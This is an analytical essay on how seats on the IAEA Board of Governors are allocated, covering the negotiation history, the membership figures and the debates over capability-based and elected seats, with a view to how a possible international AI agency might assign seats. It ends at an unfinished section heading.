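# Board seats for technologically advanced states at the IAEA, and whether an AI agency could use seats to reward restraint

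## How states get seats on the IAEA Board of Governors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, involve inspecting and accounting for material. The Agency came into being on 29 July 1957, when its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force. Every member state takes part in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The Board of Governors (the Board), a much smaller body with 35 members, runs the Agency between those meetings.

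The General Conference elects 22 members of the Board for two-year terms. The outgoing Board designates the other 13 each year, choosing the states it considers most advanced in nuclear technology. An international agency for artificial intelligence (AI), if governments ever create one, would need its own rule for assigning seats. Its drafters could copy the nuclear rule, reject it, or reverse it by giving seats to states that hold back from a dangerous technology.

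### What the Board decides and how it votes

The Board examines the Agency's accounts, programme and budget and makes recommendations on them to the General Conference. It considers applications for membership and approves safeguards agreements and the publication of safety standards. With the Conference's approval, it appoints the Director General, who heads the staff. The IAEA's *Board of Governors* page lists these tasks and gives five as the usual number of meetings a year. The Board also judges whether states have broken their safeguards obligations, which is its most contentious task.

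Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. Setting the amount of the budget requires two-thirds of those present and voting, and most other decisions require a simple majority. If all 35 members vote, a budget needs 24 votes and almost anything else needs 18, including a resolution against a particular state. A narrow majority was therefore enough to pass a resolution against Iran. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, dismissed it at the 2025 General Conference as having passed "only by a fragile majority", according to Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

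A designated member's vote counts the same as an elected member's. If all 13 designated members voted together, they could block a budget, but they would be five votes short of carrying a resolution in a full Board. This is mostly theoretical, since the 13 include the United States, Russia and China. The practical advantage of a designated seat is that its holder can return every year without being elected by the General Conference, while an elected member has to leave when its term ends or get a seat another way.

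### The rule and its arithmetic

Article VI.A.1 of the IAEA Statute requires the outgoing Board to first pick the ten states that are "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials". Source materials are uranium and thorium in the forms from which nuclear fuel is made, so a state's mines can count as well as its reactors and laboratories.

The second step is geographical. The Statute divides the world into eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. The Board checks which of these contain none of the ten. For each such area it adds one more seat, for the most advanced member there. So:

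designated seats = 10 + the number of areas with none of the ten

At present three areas are empty in this sense, which gives 13. Adding the 22 elected seats makes 35.

The size of the Board depends on which states it ranks among the world's ten most advanced, because an area gets a seat for its own leading state only if none of the ten is located there. Suppose that one year the Board ranked South Africa among the ten. South Africa would gain nothing, because it already sits as Africa's leading state, but whichever state had been tenth would drop out of the ten. If that state came from an area with others among the ten, such as Western Europe, it would lose its seat and the number of designated seats would fall from 13 to 12. If it had been the only one of the ten from its area, it would keep its seat as that area's leading state, and the number would stay at 13. In principle there could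 be as few as ten designated seats, if the ten covered all eight areas, or as many as 17, if all ten were in a single area.

The Board must designate members at least sixty days before the General Conference meets. The new members take their seats when that Conference ends and keep them until the end of the next one. The Statute does not limit how often the Board may designate the same state. Sitting designated members vote on the new designations and hold 13 of the outgoing Board's 35 votes.

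Twenty of the 22 elected seats are assigned to particular areas, and the other two are each shared by three areas. One of the shared seats goes to a state from the Middle East and South Asia, from South East Asia and the Pacific, or from the Far East. The other goes to a state from Africa, from the Middle East and South Asia, or from South East Asia and the Pacific. The Conference fills half of the 22 seats each September for two-year terms, and a member cannot be elected to the same kind of seat for two terms in a row.

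### The Board in 2026–27

On 17 September 2026 the General Conference elected Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden to serve until 2028, as the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai reported in *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026). They joined the 11 states elected a year earlier (IAEA, 2025), whose terms end in 2027. Together, the 22 states exactly fill the quota for each area.

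| Area | Seats reserved by the Statute | Elected members in 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 | Brazil, Chile, Honduras, Mexico, Peru |
| Western Europe | 4 | Belgium, Greece, Portugal, Sweden |
| Africa | 4 | Angola, Niger, Nigeria, Togo |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 | Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia (one in a floating seat) |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | Malaysia, New Zealand (one in a floating seat) |
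| Far East | 1 | Philippines |
| North America | 0 | none |

Each area group decides which states to admit, and its members need not come from the region it is named after. The Far East group, for example, includes the Philippines, which may look out of place there. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the negotiations over the Board's composition, explains that the groups also settle among themselves whose turn it is for an elected seat, so the Conference usually has little left to decide. Twelve IAEA members belong to no group, and these "arealess" states cannot be elected to the Board.

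The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) lists the 13 states designated for 2025–26: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Board designated the 13 for 2026–27 in June 2026. Brazil cannot be among them, since it now has an elected seat. Argentina has almost certainly taken its place because of how Latin America shares its designated seat.

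The official lists do not separate the ten world leaders from the three area leaders. According to Mayhew, the Board drew that line openly only once, for the first General Conference in 1957, but it is easy to reconstruct for 2025–26. Western Europe had four designated members (France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom), North America had two and the Far East had two, which accounts for eight of the ten. Russia, India, Brazil, South Africa and Australia were each the only designated member from their area. Two of them must complete the ten, and Russia and India are the obvious candidates. Brazil, South Africa and Australia would then hold their seats as the most advanced states in Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific.

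### Permanent seats and seats that rotate

Designated seats last one year, but in practice 11 of the 13 states can count on being designated again: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. South Africa is a partial exception, having lost its seat in 1977 and regained it only after apartheid. The first Board seated ten states as the most advanced in the world or in their area: Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan. All ten, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union, were on the list again for 2025–26. Mayhew reports that the United States spoke of "11 de facto permanent members" as early as 1969.

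The other two seats move between states within their areas. In Latin America, Argentina and Brazil share the seat. Mayhew's membership tables show Brazil in the designated seat and Argentina in an elected one in 1957, the reverse in 1963, and the 1957 arrangement again in 1973. More recently, the General Conference elected Argentina in September 2024, while Brazil was a designated member (American Nuclear Society, *IAEA elects new members to its Board of Governors*, 2024). When Argentina's term ended two years later, the ban on immediate re-election kept it from standing again, and Brazil moved to an elected seat, which left the designated one free for Argentina.

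Western Europe has three fixed designated members and a fourth designated seat that changes hands. Italy held a designated seat in 1973. The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024) lists Belgium among the 13 designated members for 2024–25, and the Netherlands replaced it a year later. Both countries stayed on the Board, because the Netherlands had been an elected member in 2024–25 and Belgium won an elected seat in September 2025. This swap was possible because the ban on re-election covers only a second term "in the same category".

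These swaps are hard to reconcile with the wording of Article VI.A.1. "Most advanced" is a superlative, so only one Latin American state can qualify in any one year. Argentina is unlikely to have overtaken Brazil in the summer of 2026, or Dutch nuclear engineering to have overtaken Belgian within a year. In these two areas, the criterion seems to narrow the field to a few plausible states, and diplomats then arrange for those states to take turns. There is less sign of bargaining over the other 11 seats, but also little sign that anyone redoes the ranking each June.

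### How the Board has grown

| Year | Designated seats | Elected seats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| Since China joined in 1984 | 13 | 22 | 35 |

Mayhew's tables show that three of the designated seats in 1957 and 1963 were filled from a category that no longer exists, for producers of source materials and suppliers of technical assistance. They also show that the rule for the most advanced states first covered the leading five, then nine from 1973. A tenth was added when China joined, although the amendment that put "ten" in the text took effect only on 28 December 1989, according to the official edition of the IAEA's *Statute*.

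Nearly all of the Board's growth has been in elected seats. The Board has as many designated members today as in 1957, but their share of seats has dropped from 57% to 37%. An amendment that the General Conference adopted in 1999 would expand the Board to 43 members, but too few states have accepted it.

### What "most advanced" leaves out

The Statute does not define "most advanced", though it has an article of definitions that covers terms such as "source material". It lists no indicators and gives no method for weighing a large reactor fleet against, say, a strong research programme or rich uranium deposits. The outgoing Board decides which states qualify, and it need not give reasons.

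Article VI.A.1 also does not mention nuclear weapons or any treaty. The Statute was drafted more than a decade before the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most states have renounced such weapons. Six of the 13 designated members in 2025–26 have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India has never joined the NPT. The other seven designated members have no nuclear weapons, so a state does not need them to be designated. Having them does not guarantee designation either. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and has also stayed outside the NPT, reaches the Board only by election, because India holds the one designated seat in their area.

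Article VI.A.1 also does not consider a state's conduct. The drafters can hardly have overlooked this, because they wrote conduct into other parts of the Statute. Article IV requires the Board and the Conference to consider whether a state applying to join the Agency has the "ability and willingness" to act in line with the United Nations Charter, and Article XIX lets the Conference suspend a member's rights and privileges. Article VI.A.1 is a capability criterion, which gives states seats for their technical ability, rather than a conduct criterion, which would give or remove seats based on how they behave.

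The European Union encountered this gap in June 2026, when the Board designated Russia for another year. *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, acknowledged that the decision rested on Article VI.A.1. It nonetheless called it "unacceptable" that a designated member should go on violating the territorial integrity of another member of the Agency, and argued that designated members have a special duty to respect the Charter. The EU had a conduct criterion in mind, but the article provided no basis for one. The statement ended by urging all members to comply with the Statute.

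### Why a technical seat is also a mark of rank

In the study of international relations, status is a state's recognised rank among other states, as distinct from its material power. A Board seat gives a country a vote and other governments' public acknowledgement of its rank, but does not change what reactors it has.

States present their election to the Board as a sign of international trust. After Saudi Arabia's election in September 2025, the Saudi Press Agency spoke of "the international community's confidence" in the Kingdom, as quoted in Express TV's *Saudi Arabia Elects a Member to the Board of Governors* (2025). The Moroccan state news agency MAP said Morocco's election reflected international trust in the country. These statements should be discounted a little, because official news agencies routinely praise their own governments. They are better evidence of what a government wants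 its public to believe than of what other states think. Competition for seats is firmer evidence that states value them, because campaigning takes effort. *Philippines Elected to International Nuclear Body* (2025) describes the country's campaign for the Far East seat that year as "intense". The Philippines won the seat over Kazakhstan, which had spent three decades trying to join any area group.

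All of those were elected seats, which rotate, and most members with an area group can hope to hold one at some point. A designated seat is a much stronger signal of status. Peers designate a state by name, on their own judgement, under a rule that openly ranks states, and they usually designate it again every year. The drafters may have wanted only to get the right expertise on the Board, but a rule that separates the most advanced states from the rest will confer status anyway.

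Restraint here means verifiably not building, or giving up, a dangerous capability that a state has or could acquire. A country with no prospect of building a bomb is therefore not exercising restraint. A state that holds back can lose power and perhaps prestige, and a seat on a governing board is one of the few kinds of prestige that an international agency can give. Opinions differ on whether seats should go to states for their capability, for their restraint, or on neither basis. One view is that seats should follow capability, because an agency cannot oversee a technology without the states that possess it. Critics answer that such seats rank sovereign states unfairly and then keep the ranking in place. A third view is that an agency could offer seats as a reward to states that hold back.

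## The case for giving seats to the most technologically advanced states

Supporters of capability seats argue that the most technologically advanced states should have guaranteed seats because an agency needs their cooperation to work. When governments were negotiating the IAEA's Statute in the mid-1950s, only a handful of countries produced fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can fuel reactors or bombs) in quantity. They included the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and Canada. A few others mined uranium or had good nuclear laboratories, and most had neither. An agency that hoped to spread nuclear power would depend on a few governments for its material and much of its expertise, and those governments could always deal with customers directly. They were unlikely to hand over uranium or open their plants to inspectors on the orders of a body they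 could not influence.

Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who both worked for the US government on the negotiations that created the Agency, wrote in *Atoms for Peace* that the negotiators decided early on to concentrate authority in the Board because most contributions would come from the very few states with fissile material or large uranium resources, and those states were sure to play a large role on the Board. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, got the power to approve the budget.

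Other governments made the same case later. In 1969, according to Mayhew, India endorsed the view that the Board needed geographical balance but also needed the most advanced states to take part "directly and continuously". In 1977 the United States argued that technical advancement and financial support for the Agency should count alongside geography.

Influence also mattered to states that expected the Agency to inspect them. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) explains that governments wanted permanent seats because the Board's decisions could vitally affect their own nuclear programmes. In 1956 Homi Bhabha, the physicist who spoke for India, objected to a clause under which the Agency could demand custody of a country's surplus plutonium, because it would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the states that the Agency helped. This part of the argument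 fits India better than the great powers, because safeguards under the 1956 Statute would fall mainly on states that received assistance, and the leading producers did not expect to ask for any.

### From 16 seats to 23

In March 1954 the United States sent the Soviet Union a first outline of the Agency, which promised the principal contributors places on the Board and suggested special voting rights for them on matters such as the allocation of fissile material. The negotiators later considered weighted voting, in which a state's voting power would depend on its contributions, but they dropped it largely because they could not easily compare contributions of different materials. They also considered permanent seats for the leading atomic powers but gave up because, as Bechhoefer and Stein report, they could not devise lasting criteria. In July 1955 the Soviet Union insisted that no state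 should have a privileged position, but in October it proposed permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

Eight states worked out the draft that the United States circulated in August 1955: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Portugal, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It provided for a Board of 16, with five seats for the most important contributors of technical assistance and fissile material and five for the principal producers and contributors of source material. The General Conference would elect only the other six. Israel commented that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

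Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union then joined the group, and the twelve met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. The Board was their hardest problem. Belgium, which controlled the Congo's uranium, claimed representation for all producers of source material "as a right accruing to them as producers", arguing that without them there would be no Agency. In the IAEA's *Personal Reflections* (1997), Bertrand Goldschmidt, a member of the French delegation, recalls the producers' "intransigence". The Soviet Union and India were pressing for broad geographical representation, and everyone wanted a Board small enough to work.

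They settled on 23 seats and eight areas. The first Board, which took office in October 1957, shows how the compromise worked:

| How members qualified | Seats | Members in 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Five most advanced states | 5 | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| Most advanced state in each area without one of the five | 5 | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
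| Other producers of source material | 2 | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| Supplier of technical assistance | 1 | Sweden |
| Election by the General Conference | 10 | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, South Korea, Turkey |

Under the August 1955 draft, a state had to contribute to the Agency to qualify for one of the ten unelected seats. The twelve also dropped that condition in the new text, so the five leading states could keep their seats whether or not they contributed.

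When 82 states met in New York that autumn to finish the Statute, Denmark and Iran tried to restore contributions as a criterion. The Danish delegate said nobody in the room would want an advanced state to sit on the Board if it was unwilling to contribute. South Africa replied that it was hard to value contributions, or even to decide which transactions should count. The sponsors withdrew their amendment. South Africa's objection was reasonable, but it applied at least as strongly to the rule it was defending, because officials can weigh a shipment of uranium more easily than they can rank countries by how advanced their technology is.

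The twelve also defended the rest of their text. The US delegate called it a "finely balanced compromise" and warned that changing even a small part would affect the whole. Amendments needed a two-thirds majority. Liberia proposed a ninth area so that Africa and the Middle East would each be sure of an elected seat. Its proposal lost by 31 votes to 15. A proposal by Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria to guarantee the existing joint area two elected seats tied at 26 votes each and also failed. The Conference then approved the whole article by 71 votes to 1. Critics won a provision for a general review of the Statute a few years later, but the members never asked for one.

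### What the authors of the rule gained

Eleven of the twelve negotiating states had designated seats on the first Board. The twelfth, Belgium, was waiting its turn, because a producer of source material could not hold the same kind of seat two years in a row. Only Japan and Sweden gained designated seats without taking part in the negotiations.

India did especially well from regional designation. In February 1956 its delegation was the first to propose eight areas, and the final list differs from India's in little more than two names. In March it warned that a few industrially advanced countries were likely to dominate the Board, which would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Regional designation partly met that concern by giving lasting seats to states outside Europe and North America. It also suited India because South Asia was a separate area, where Pakistan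 was the only serious rival. If South Asia had been joined to the Far East, India would have had to compete with Japan. India took the South Asian seat in 1957, was defending the principle behind the formula by 1969, and stayed on the Board after its 1974 nuclear test.

South Africa also helped shape the formula. Donald Sole, who did most of his delegation's bargaining in Washington, recalls in the same IAEA volume that the formula was largely Bhabha's initiative and rested on a prior understanding between their two delegations. Sole says he added the phrase "including the production of source materials" himself, to strengthen South Africa's claim as a major uranium producer. He was writing some forty years later and may have overstated his own role. But the phrase did help South Africa, and Fischer, who also took part in the talks as a South African diplomat, confirms that the formula came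 from India.

According to Fischer, the delegates understood that the five regional seats would go to Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa, though the text named none of them. All but Japan belonged to the negotiating group.

The formula may not be a neutral estimate of whom the Agency needed, since at least one of its phrases seems to have been written to fit a particular country. This doesn't refute the case for capability seats. The negotiators included most of the states with material or expertise to offer, so a rule based purely on the Agency's needs would have favoured many of the same countries.

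### Egypt's demand for proof

Commenting on the 1955 draft, Egypt said that if superiority in atomic energy and the production of nuclear material were to decide who sat on the Board, the countries claiming that superiority should have to prove it. Mayhew records no direct reply. The closest is Belgium's assertion of a right to representation, which does not address proof.

Proving uranium production would have been awkward in 1956 because producers were selling their output to the American and British weapons programmes, and some of the production figures were secret. The August 1955 draft had dealt with this by naming eight countries to share the five producers' seats. Fischer says the countries were named partly because of this secrecy and partly because some states had to be included to achieve an acceptable political balance.

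The final Statute still named four of the producers, but for the leading states it relied on the words "most advanced" and a shared understanding of what they meant. This worked as long as everyone had the same list in mind. But a state left off the list had no standard to appeal to, and later attempts to agree on one failed. Egypt's request was reasonable, and the functional argument gives no grounds for refusing it. If an agency needs certain states because of what they can provide, it ought to be able to say what that is.

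### China's seat in 1984

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, but for years the government in Taipei represented the country at the Agency. The Board accepted Beijing as China's only legitimate representative in 1971, and Beijing did not decide to join until 1983.

By June 1984 the members had spent years arguing about a few more elected seats for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia. But that month the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend giving China a seat by raising the number of "most advanced" members from nine to ten. The General Conference adopted the amendment later that year, and China took its seat at once, before the amendment came into force.

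The old text may already have had room for China. If the Board had counted China among the nine and treated India as the leading state of its own area, four areas would have had none of the nine, and the total would still have been 13. The amendment made room for China without moving any other state down the list.

Those who hold the functional view think the rule worked as it should here. China had a large nuclear establishment, and an agency that hoped to oversee nuclear technology was better off with China inside. But China was a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, and the Board did not ask it to accept any limit on its weapons in return. Many of the states still waiting for more elected seats had renounced nuclear weapons. Canada questioned whether it was proper to reopen the question of elected seats so soon after the Board had agreed to add a seat for China. A criterion based on capability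 does not count restraint, and the Board saw no need to compensate for that in 1984.

China joined the NPT in 1992, after eight years on the Board, and a defender could argue that taking part may have drawn it towards the rules. This is possible, but France joined the treaty in the same year after holding a designated seat since 1957, so the seat can't explain much about the timing.

### Does the argument explain why the Board has lasted?

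The formula has lasted. Fischer notes that every state assured of a continuous seat in 1956 still had one in 1997, apart from South Africa's absence between 1977 and 1995. The Soviet Union and the United States sat on the same Board throughout the Cold War, although in 1954 the Americans had been preparing to go ahead without the Soviets.

The original reason for the seats did not last nearly as well. Bechhoefer and Stein wrote in 1957 that the Board's powers and composition could be justified to the world only if the Agency soon supplied substantial quantities of fissile material for power plants, which it never did. The United States offered the Agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 at the end of the New York conference, but many members of Congress preferred to supply countries directly, so that they could choose the recipients and apply American safeguards. The Agency did not become a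 bank for nuclear material or, to any great extent, a broker. The leading states kept their seats but did most of their nuclear business outside the Agency.

A more political version of the argument still holds. The Agency's inspections became much more important after the NPT, and the Board's judgments about them carry more weight when the major nuclear states help make them. Expertise and money still matter too. This seems to me a better case for the seats than the original one, but it supports seating powerful states, and technical advancement is only a rough guide to which states are powerful.

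Entrenchment is the other obvious explanation for why the rule has lasted. Designated members vote on the next designations, and an amendment to the Statute needs acceptance by two-thirds of the Agency's members. The 1999 amendment to enlarge the Board needed 120 acceptances and had 68 by 2025. A rule this hard to change could last for decades without working especially well. The functional argument explains well why the great powers were willing to join, but entrenchment probably explains more of why the same countries still hold seats.

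A secure seat also does not guarantee steady participation. The United States suspended its participation in 1982–83, an episode that has its own chapter in the IAEA memoirs. It did so in response to a vote against Israel's delegation in the General Conference, where the United States has one vote like every other member. Supporters of capability seats could cite this as evidence for their side, since the decision came from the body in which the United States had no special position. Still, its influence on the Board was not enough to keep it participating.

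Other organisations have handled the same dependence in different ways. Bechhoefer and Stein compare the Board with the planned council of a maritime organisation, in which 12 of 16 seats would go to the states with the largest interests in shipping and seaborne trade. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund weight votes by contributions. The World Health Organization elects its whole executive body, although it also depends on its members' money and expertise. An agency that needs certain states has a good reason to give them influence, but not necessarily through reserved seats.

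### Do capability seats encourage states to build up technology?

In theory, reserving seats for the most advanced states gives a state just below the cutoff for a seat a reason to advance, and a state just above it a reason not to fall behind. This incentive should be strongest between neighbours, because the rule compares states within each area. Argentina and Brazil are the obvious test, and they took turns holding the seat.

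The incentive is probably weak. A nuclear programme costs far more than one vote among 35 is worth, and most states can get that vote by election from time to time. Arguing about the rule is also much cheaper than building reactors. South Africa got the rule worded to count its uranium. In 1969 Belgium proposed that the Board consider installed nuclear power capacity and fuel-cycle activity, which both suited Belgium as a small industrial country with a serious nuclear programme.

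Growing nuclear programmes led states to demand seats. West Germany and Italy both held designated seats after the Board's enlargement in 1973. Spain argued in the 1980s that countries which had made progress in nuclear energy now wanted a greater international role, and that it "may even be dangerous to ignore that wish". These states seem to have developed the technology before claiming a seat. Their claims are still a problem for anyone who wants to reward restraint, because they rest on the idea that more technology justifies more influence.

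Falling behind technologically has done states little harm either. Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023 and was still a designated member in 2025–26. Australia has held a designated seat since 1957 without ever operating a power reactor. Read literally, the rule could penalise a state for giving up advanced technology, but the Board usually designates the same states every year, which has mostly removed that risk.

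In 1969 Pakistan argued that if the Board had to have permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them. This would have created a much worse incentive by tying the most secure seats directly to nuclear weapons, but the proposal found little support. The rule that survived does not require a state to have nuclear weapons, though renouncing them does not strengthen its claim to a seat either.

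## The case that technology-based seats rank states unfairly

Some governments object to reserving any seats for advanced states, even if the list of those states is accurate. Article IV.C of the Statute bases the Agency on the sovereign equality of all its members. Critics argue that such an organisation should not have a privileged group of members, especially one that reappoints itself each year.

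States objected to such seats before the Agency existed. By early 1956, Burma and Denmark had criticized the seats for producers of nuclear material in their comments on the draft Statute. Mayhew records that Burma warned of a "monopoly" and Denmark of "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Denmark could accept a privilege that states earned by contributing to the Agency, and later that year it tried to write contributions back into the rule. The Philippines went further in 1988, when its delegate told the Board that "differentiation in membership" could not be justified in a body open to all states. The delegate added that the small group who negotiated the Statute had seen the matter differently.

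Iran took up the argument in 2015, telling the General Conference that the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states put the Conference beneath a body on which most members could never sit. This was an exaggeration, since most members can stand for election and Iran itself held an elected seat in 1963. Iran also had an obvious motive, because the Board had been pressing it about its nuclear programme for more than a decade. Britain replied that the Board was "the Agency's highest policy-making body", but this does little to justify the arrangement, because the Board's importance makes fair access to its seats matter more.

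Sovereign equality is a weak legal argument against designated seats. The United Nations Charter rests on the same principle and still gives five states permanent seats on the Security Council. The United States said in 1977 that it considered the principle fundamental, but that equitable representation did not mean serving on the Board equally often. It added that the states which adopted the Statute had found its terms acceptable. That point is less persuasive for the two-thirds of today's members who joined after 1957 and had to accept the existing rule. They can reasonably expect a justification for designated seats, even though they can't claim that the seats are illegal.

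### How unequal the Board is

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed five more elected seats, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. The IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute* (1977) gives their figures, some of which are fractions because areas share the two floating seats.

| Area in 1977 | Members | Designated seats | Elected seats | Share of members on the Board |
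|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Latin America | 19 | 1 | 5 | 32% |
| Western Europe | 23 | 4 | 4 | 35% |
| Eastern Europe | 11 | 1 | 3 | 36% |
| Africa | 25 | 1 | 4⅓ | 21% |
| Middle East and South Asia | 16 | 1 | 2⅔ | 23% |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 7 | 1 | 1⅔ | 38% |
| Far East | 6 | 1 | 1⅓ | 39% |
| All areas | 109 | 12 | 22 | 31% |

Africa had 25 of the 109 members, or 23%, but only about 16% of the seats (Pakistan's delegate said 15%). Western Europe had two fewer members than Africa but nearly three more seats. The whole difference came from designated seats, since Africa had slightly more elected ones. Africa and Latin America each had one designated seat, but Latin America had more elected seats for fewer members. Part of Africa's disadvantage therefore came from ranking states by technology, and part from ordinary bargaining between regions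 over elected seats.

The sponsors tried to change only how seats were divided among regions. Pakistan's governor said one could argue about reserving more than a third of the seats for advanced states, but that the sponsors preferred not to "impugn a privilege" as old as the Agency. They focused on how long states in their two areas had to wait for a seat. Leaving aside designated members, 39 states in those areas competed for seven elected seats. Each could expect a two-year term about every 11 years, with a gap of just over nine years between terms. In the other six areas, the gap was less than six years.

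Elections could be unfair too. In both 1961 and 1962, the General Conference elected no African state. As a remedy, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend its meetings without a vote, which a few governors called "second-class membership".

Egypt complained more broadly in 1983 that the Board represented a steadily shrinking share of the membership. The figures below for 1957, 1963 and 1973 are Egypt's. The 2026 membership figure comes from the Chinese news site 华声在线, whose article *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (2026) reported that Timor-Leste would become the 182nd member once it completed its accession.

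| Year | Members | Board seats | Share of members on the Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 23 | 38% |
| 1963 | 75 | 25 | 33% |
| 1973 | 103 | 34 | 33% |
| 1977 | 109 | 34 | 31% |
| 2026 | 181 | 35 | 19% |

In Egypt's figures, the share fell by five points between 1957 and 1963, then hardly moved for ten years because the 1973 enlargement kept pace with new members. The large fall came later. Since 1977 the Agency has gained 72 members and the Board one seat, for China.

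An ordinary member now waits much longer for a turn than in 1977, when the average was about nine years. Apart from the 13 designated members and the 12 states that have no area, 156 states share 22 elected seats, so each can expect a two-year term about once every 14 years. If the Board abolished designated seats and rotated all 35 among the states that have an area, each would get a turn slightly more often than once every ten years. The growth in membership since 1977 has therefore added about five years to the cycle, slightly more than the designated seats add today.

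### The campaign for more seats

A committee of the General Conference debated the proposal in September 1977 (IAEA, *Record of the Fifth Meeting*, 1978). The United States, which wanted technology and financial contributions to count as well as geography, noted that 14 Board members from North America and Europe paid more than 80% of assessed contributions, the dues that members owe to the Agency's budget. Bangladesh answered that Western democracies did not base representation on wealth. Argentina argued more persuasively that Article VI.A.1 already rewarded technical advancement with designated seats. If advancement also decided how many elected seats an area received, the same states would be rewarded twice for it.

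Not all the critics rejected capability as a ground for seats. Niger thought it absurd that areas containing the principal uranium producers should lack the means to make themselves heard. Pakistan had told the Board in June that Iran, Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had substantial nuclear programmes but no seat between them. These are arguments for ranking states differently, so they fit poorly with an appeal to equality.

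The Philippines raised the more serious objection that inspections took place mainly in developing countries, while industrialised countries had more influence over the Board's decisions about them. The Agency's safeguards budget had grown tenfold since 1970. A government has more reason to object to other states holding permanent seats on a body that judges its conduct than to a long wait for a committee seat.

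The sponsors also wanted to abolish the ban on immediate re-election, which applies to elected members but not to designated ones. Nigeria said the Security Council was the only other body in the UN system with such a rule. The United Kingdom thought abolishing the ban would contradict the sponsors' aim of giving more states a turn, because it would let one state keep a seat. The ban does spread the elected seats more widely, and without it large regional powers might hold some of them for years. But it also makes the difference between designated and elected members very visible.

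None of this produced an amendment. In 1978 the sponsors reduced their request from five seats to two, one for each area, but still could not get agreement. The Conference kept asking the Board for further consultations, and in 1982 Nigeria called the process a "vicious circle".

By then Spain had widened the dispute. Spain, and later Italy, proposed a Board of 44 with more designated seats as well as more elected ones. Spain's 1985 plan had 20 designated seats and Italy's 1986 plan had 17, and both gave seven of these to Western Europe. Under either plan, Africa would have had eight seats in all and Western Europe 11. Zambia had already complained in 1983 that the correction of a simple imbalance had turned into "the thorny problem of amending Article VI as a whole". The European plans offered some relief to the countries that started the campaign, but would also have enlarged the privileged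 group of states with designated seats.

By 1988, the only concrete change after eleven years of consultations was that the Board had opened its committees on technical assistance and on administration and the budget to states without Board seats.

### Would a larger Board work less well?

The main objection to all these proposals was that a larger Board would be less efficient. The United Kingdom argued in 1977 that a deliberative body loses efficiency beyond a certain size, and that other UN organisations had always ended up adding more seats than their members first proposed. Canada said that three years was too short a time to judge a 34-member Board, and that the Board already had room for more than half of the members with permanent missions in Vienna. The United States admitted that the best size was hard to specify, but considered the existing one reasonable.

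In 1987 the United States set out its case against a 44-member Board in more detail. It argued that the chair would find it harder to consult everyone, and that members would find it harder to reach consensus and would rely more on bargaining between political groupings. Meetings would cost more and be harder to schedule, and the Board might turn from an executive body into a legislative one. Italy and four other European states replied that a larger Board would reduce the pressure on the chair.

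Neither side measured how a board's size affects its work. Nigeria compared the proposed 39 seats with 56 on the governing body of the International Labour Organization, 48 on UNESCO's executive board and 42 on the council of the Food and Agriculture Organization. The comparison shows that larger boards can function, though none of those three has to judge whether a state has diverted nuclear material. Egypt claimed that the IAEA Board was working better than ever after its enlargements, but this was only an impression.

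The voting rules give little support to the objection that a larger Board would find it harder to reach decisions. Most decisions would need 22 votes on a full Board of 43, compared with 18 now. The worry about consensus is more plausible, because governors often prefer to negotiate until nobody objects, and each extra member is another state that could object.

The objectors' later conduct weakens their case. They accepted an extra seat for China in 1984 without discussion, though a single seat is a small burden and this proves little by itself. But in 1999 the General Conference voted almost unanimously for a Board of 43, four more than the 39 that had seemed too many in 1977. The Soviet Union, which also opposed the 1977 proposal, had said that the optimum was to seat about a third of the members, which would take about 60 seats today.

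Efficiency also has no bearing on who should hold the seats. Yugoslavia's governor said in 1977 that he could imagine a very efficient Board made up only of nuclear-weapon states, and that he would not accept it. A Board of 35 could reserve fewer seats and rotate more of them. In 1982 Nigeria suggested redistributing the existing seats, although in 1977 it had said that no region would ever give one up. To defend the present distribution, the advanced states must return to the argument that the Agency needs them in particular.

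### The amendment of 1999

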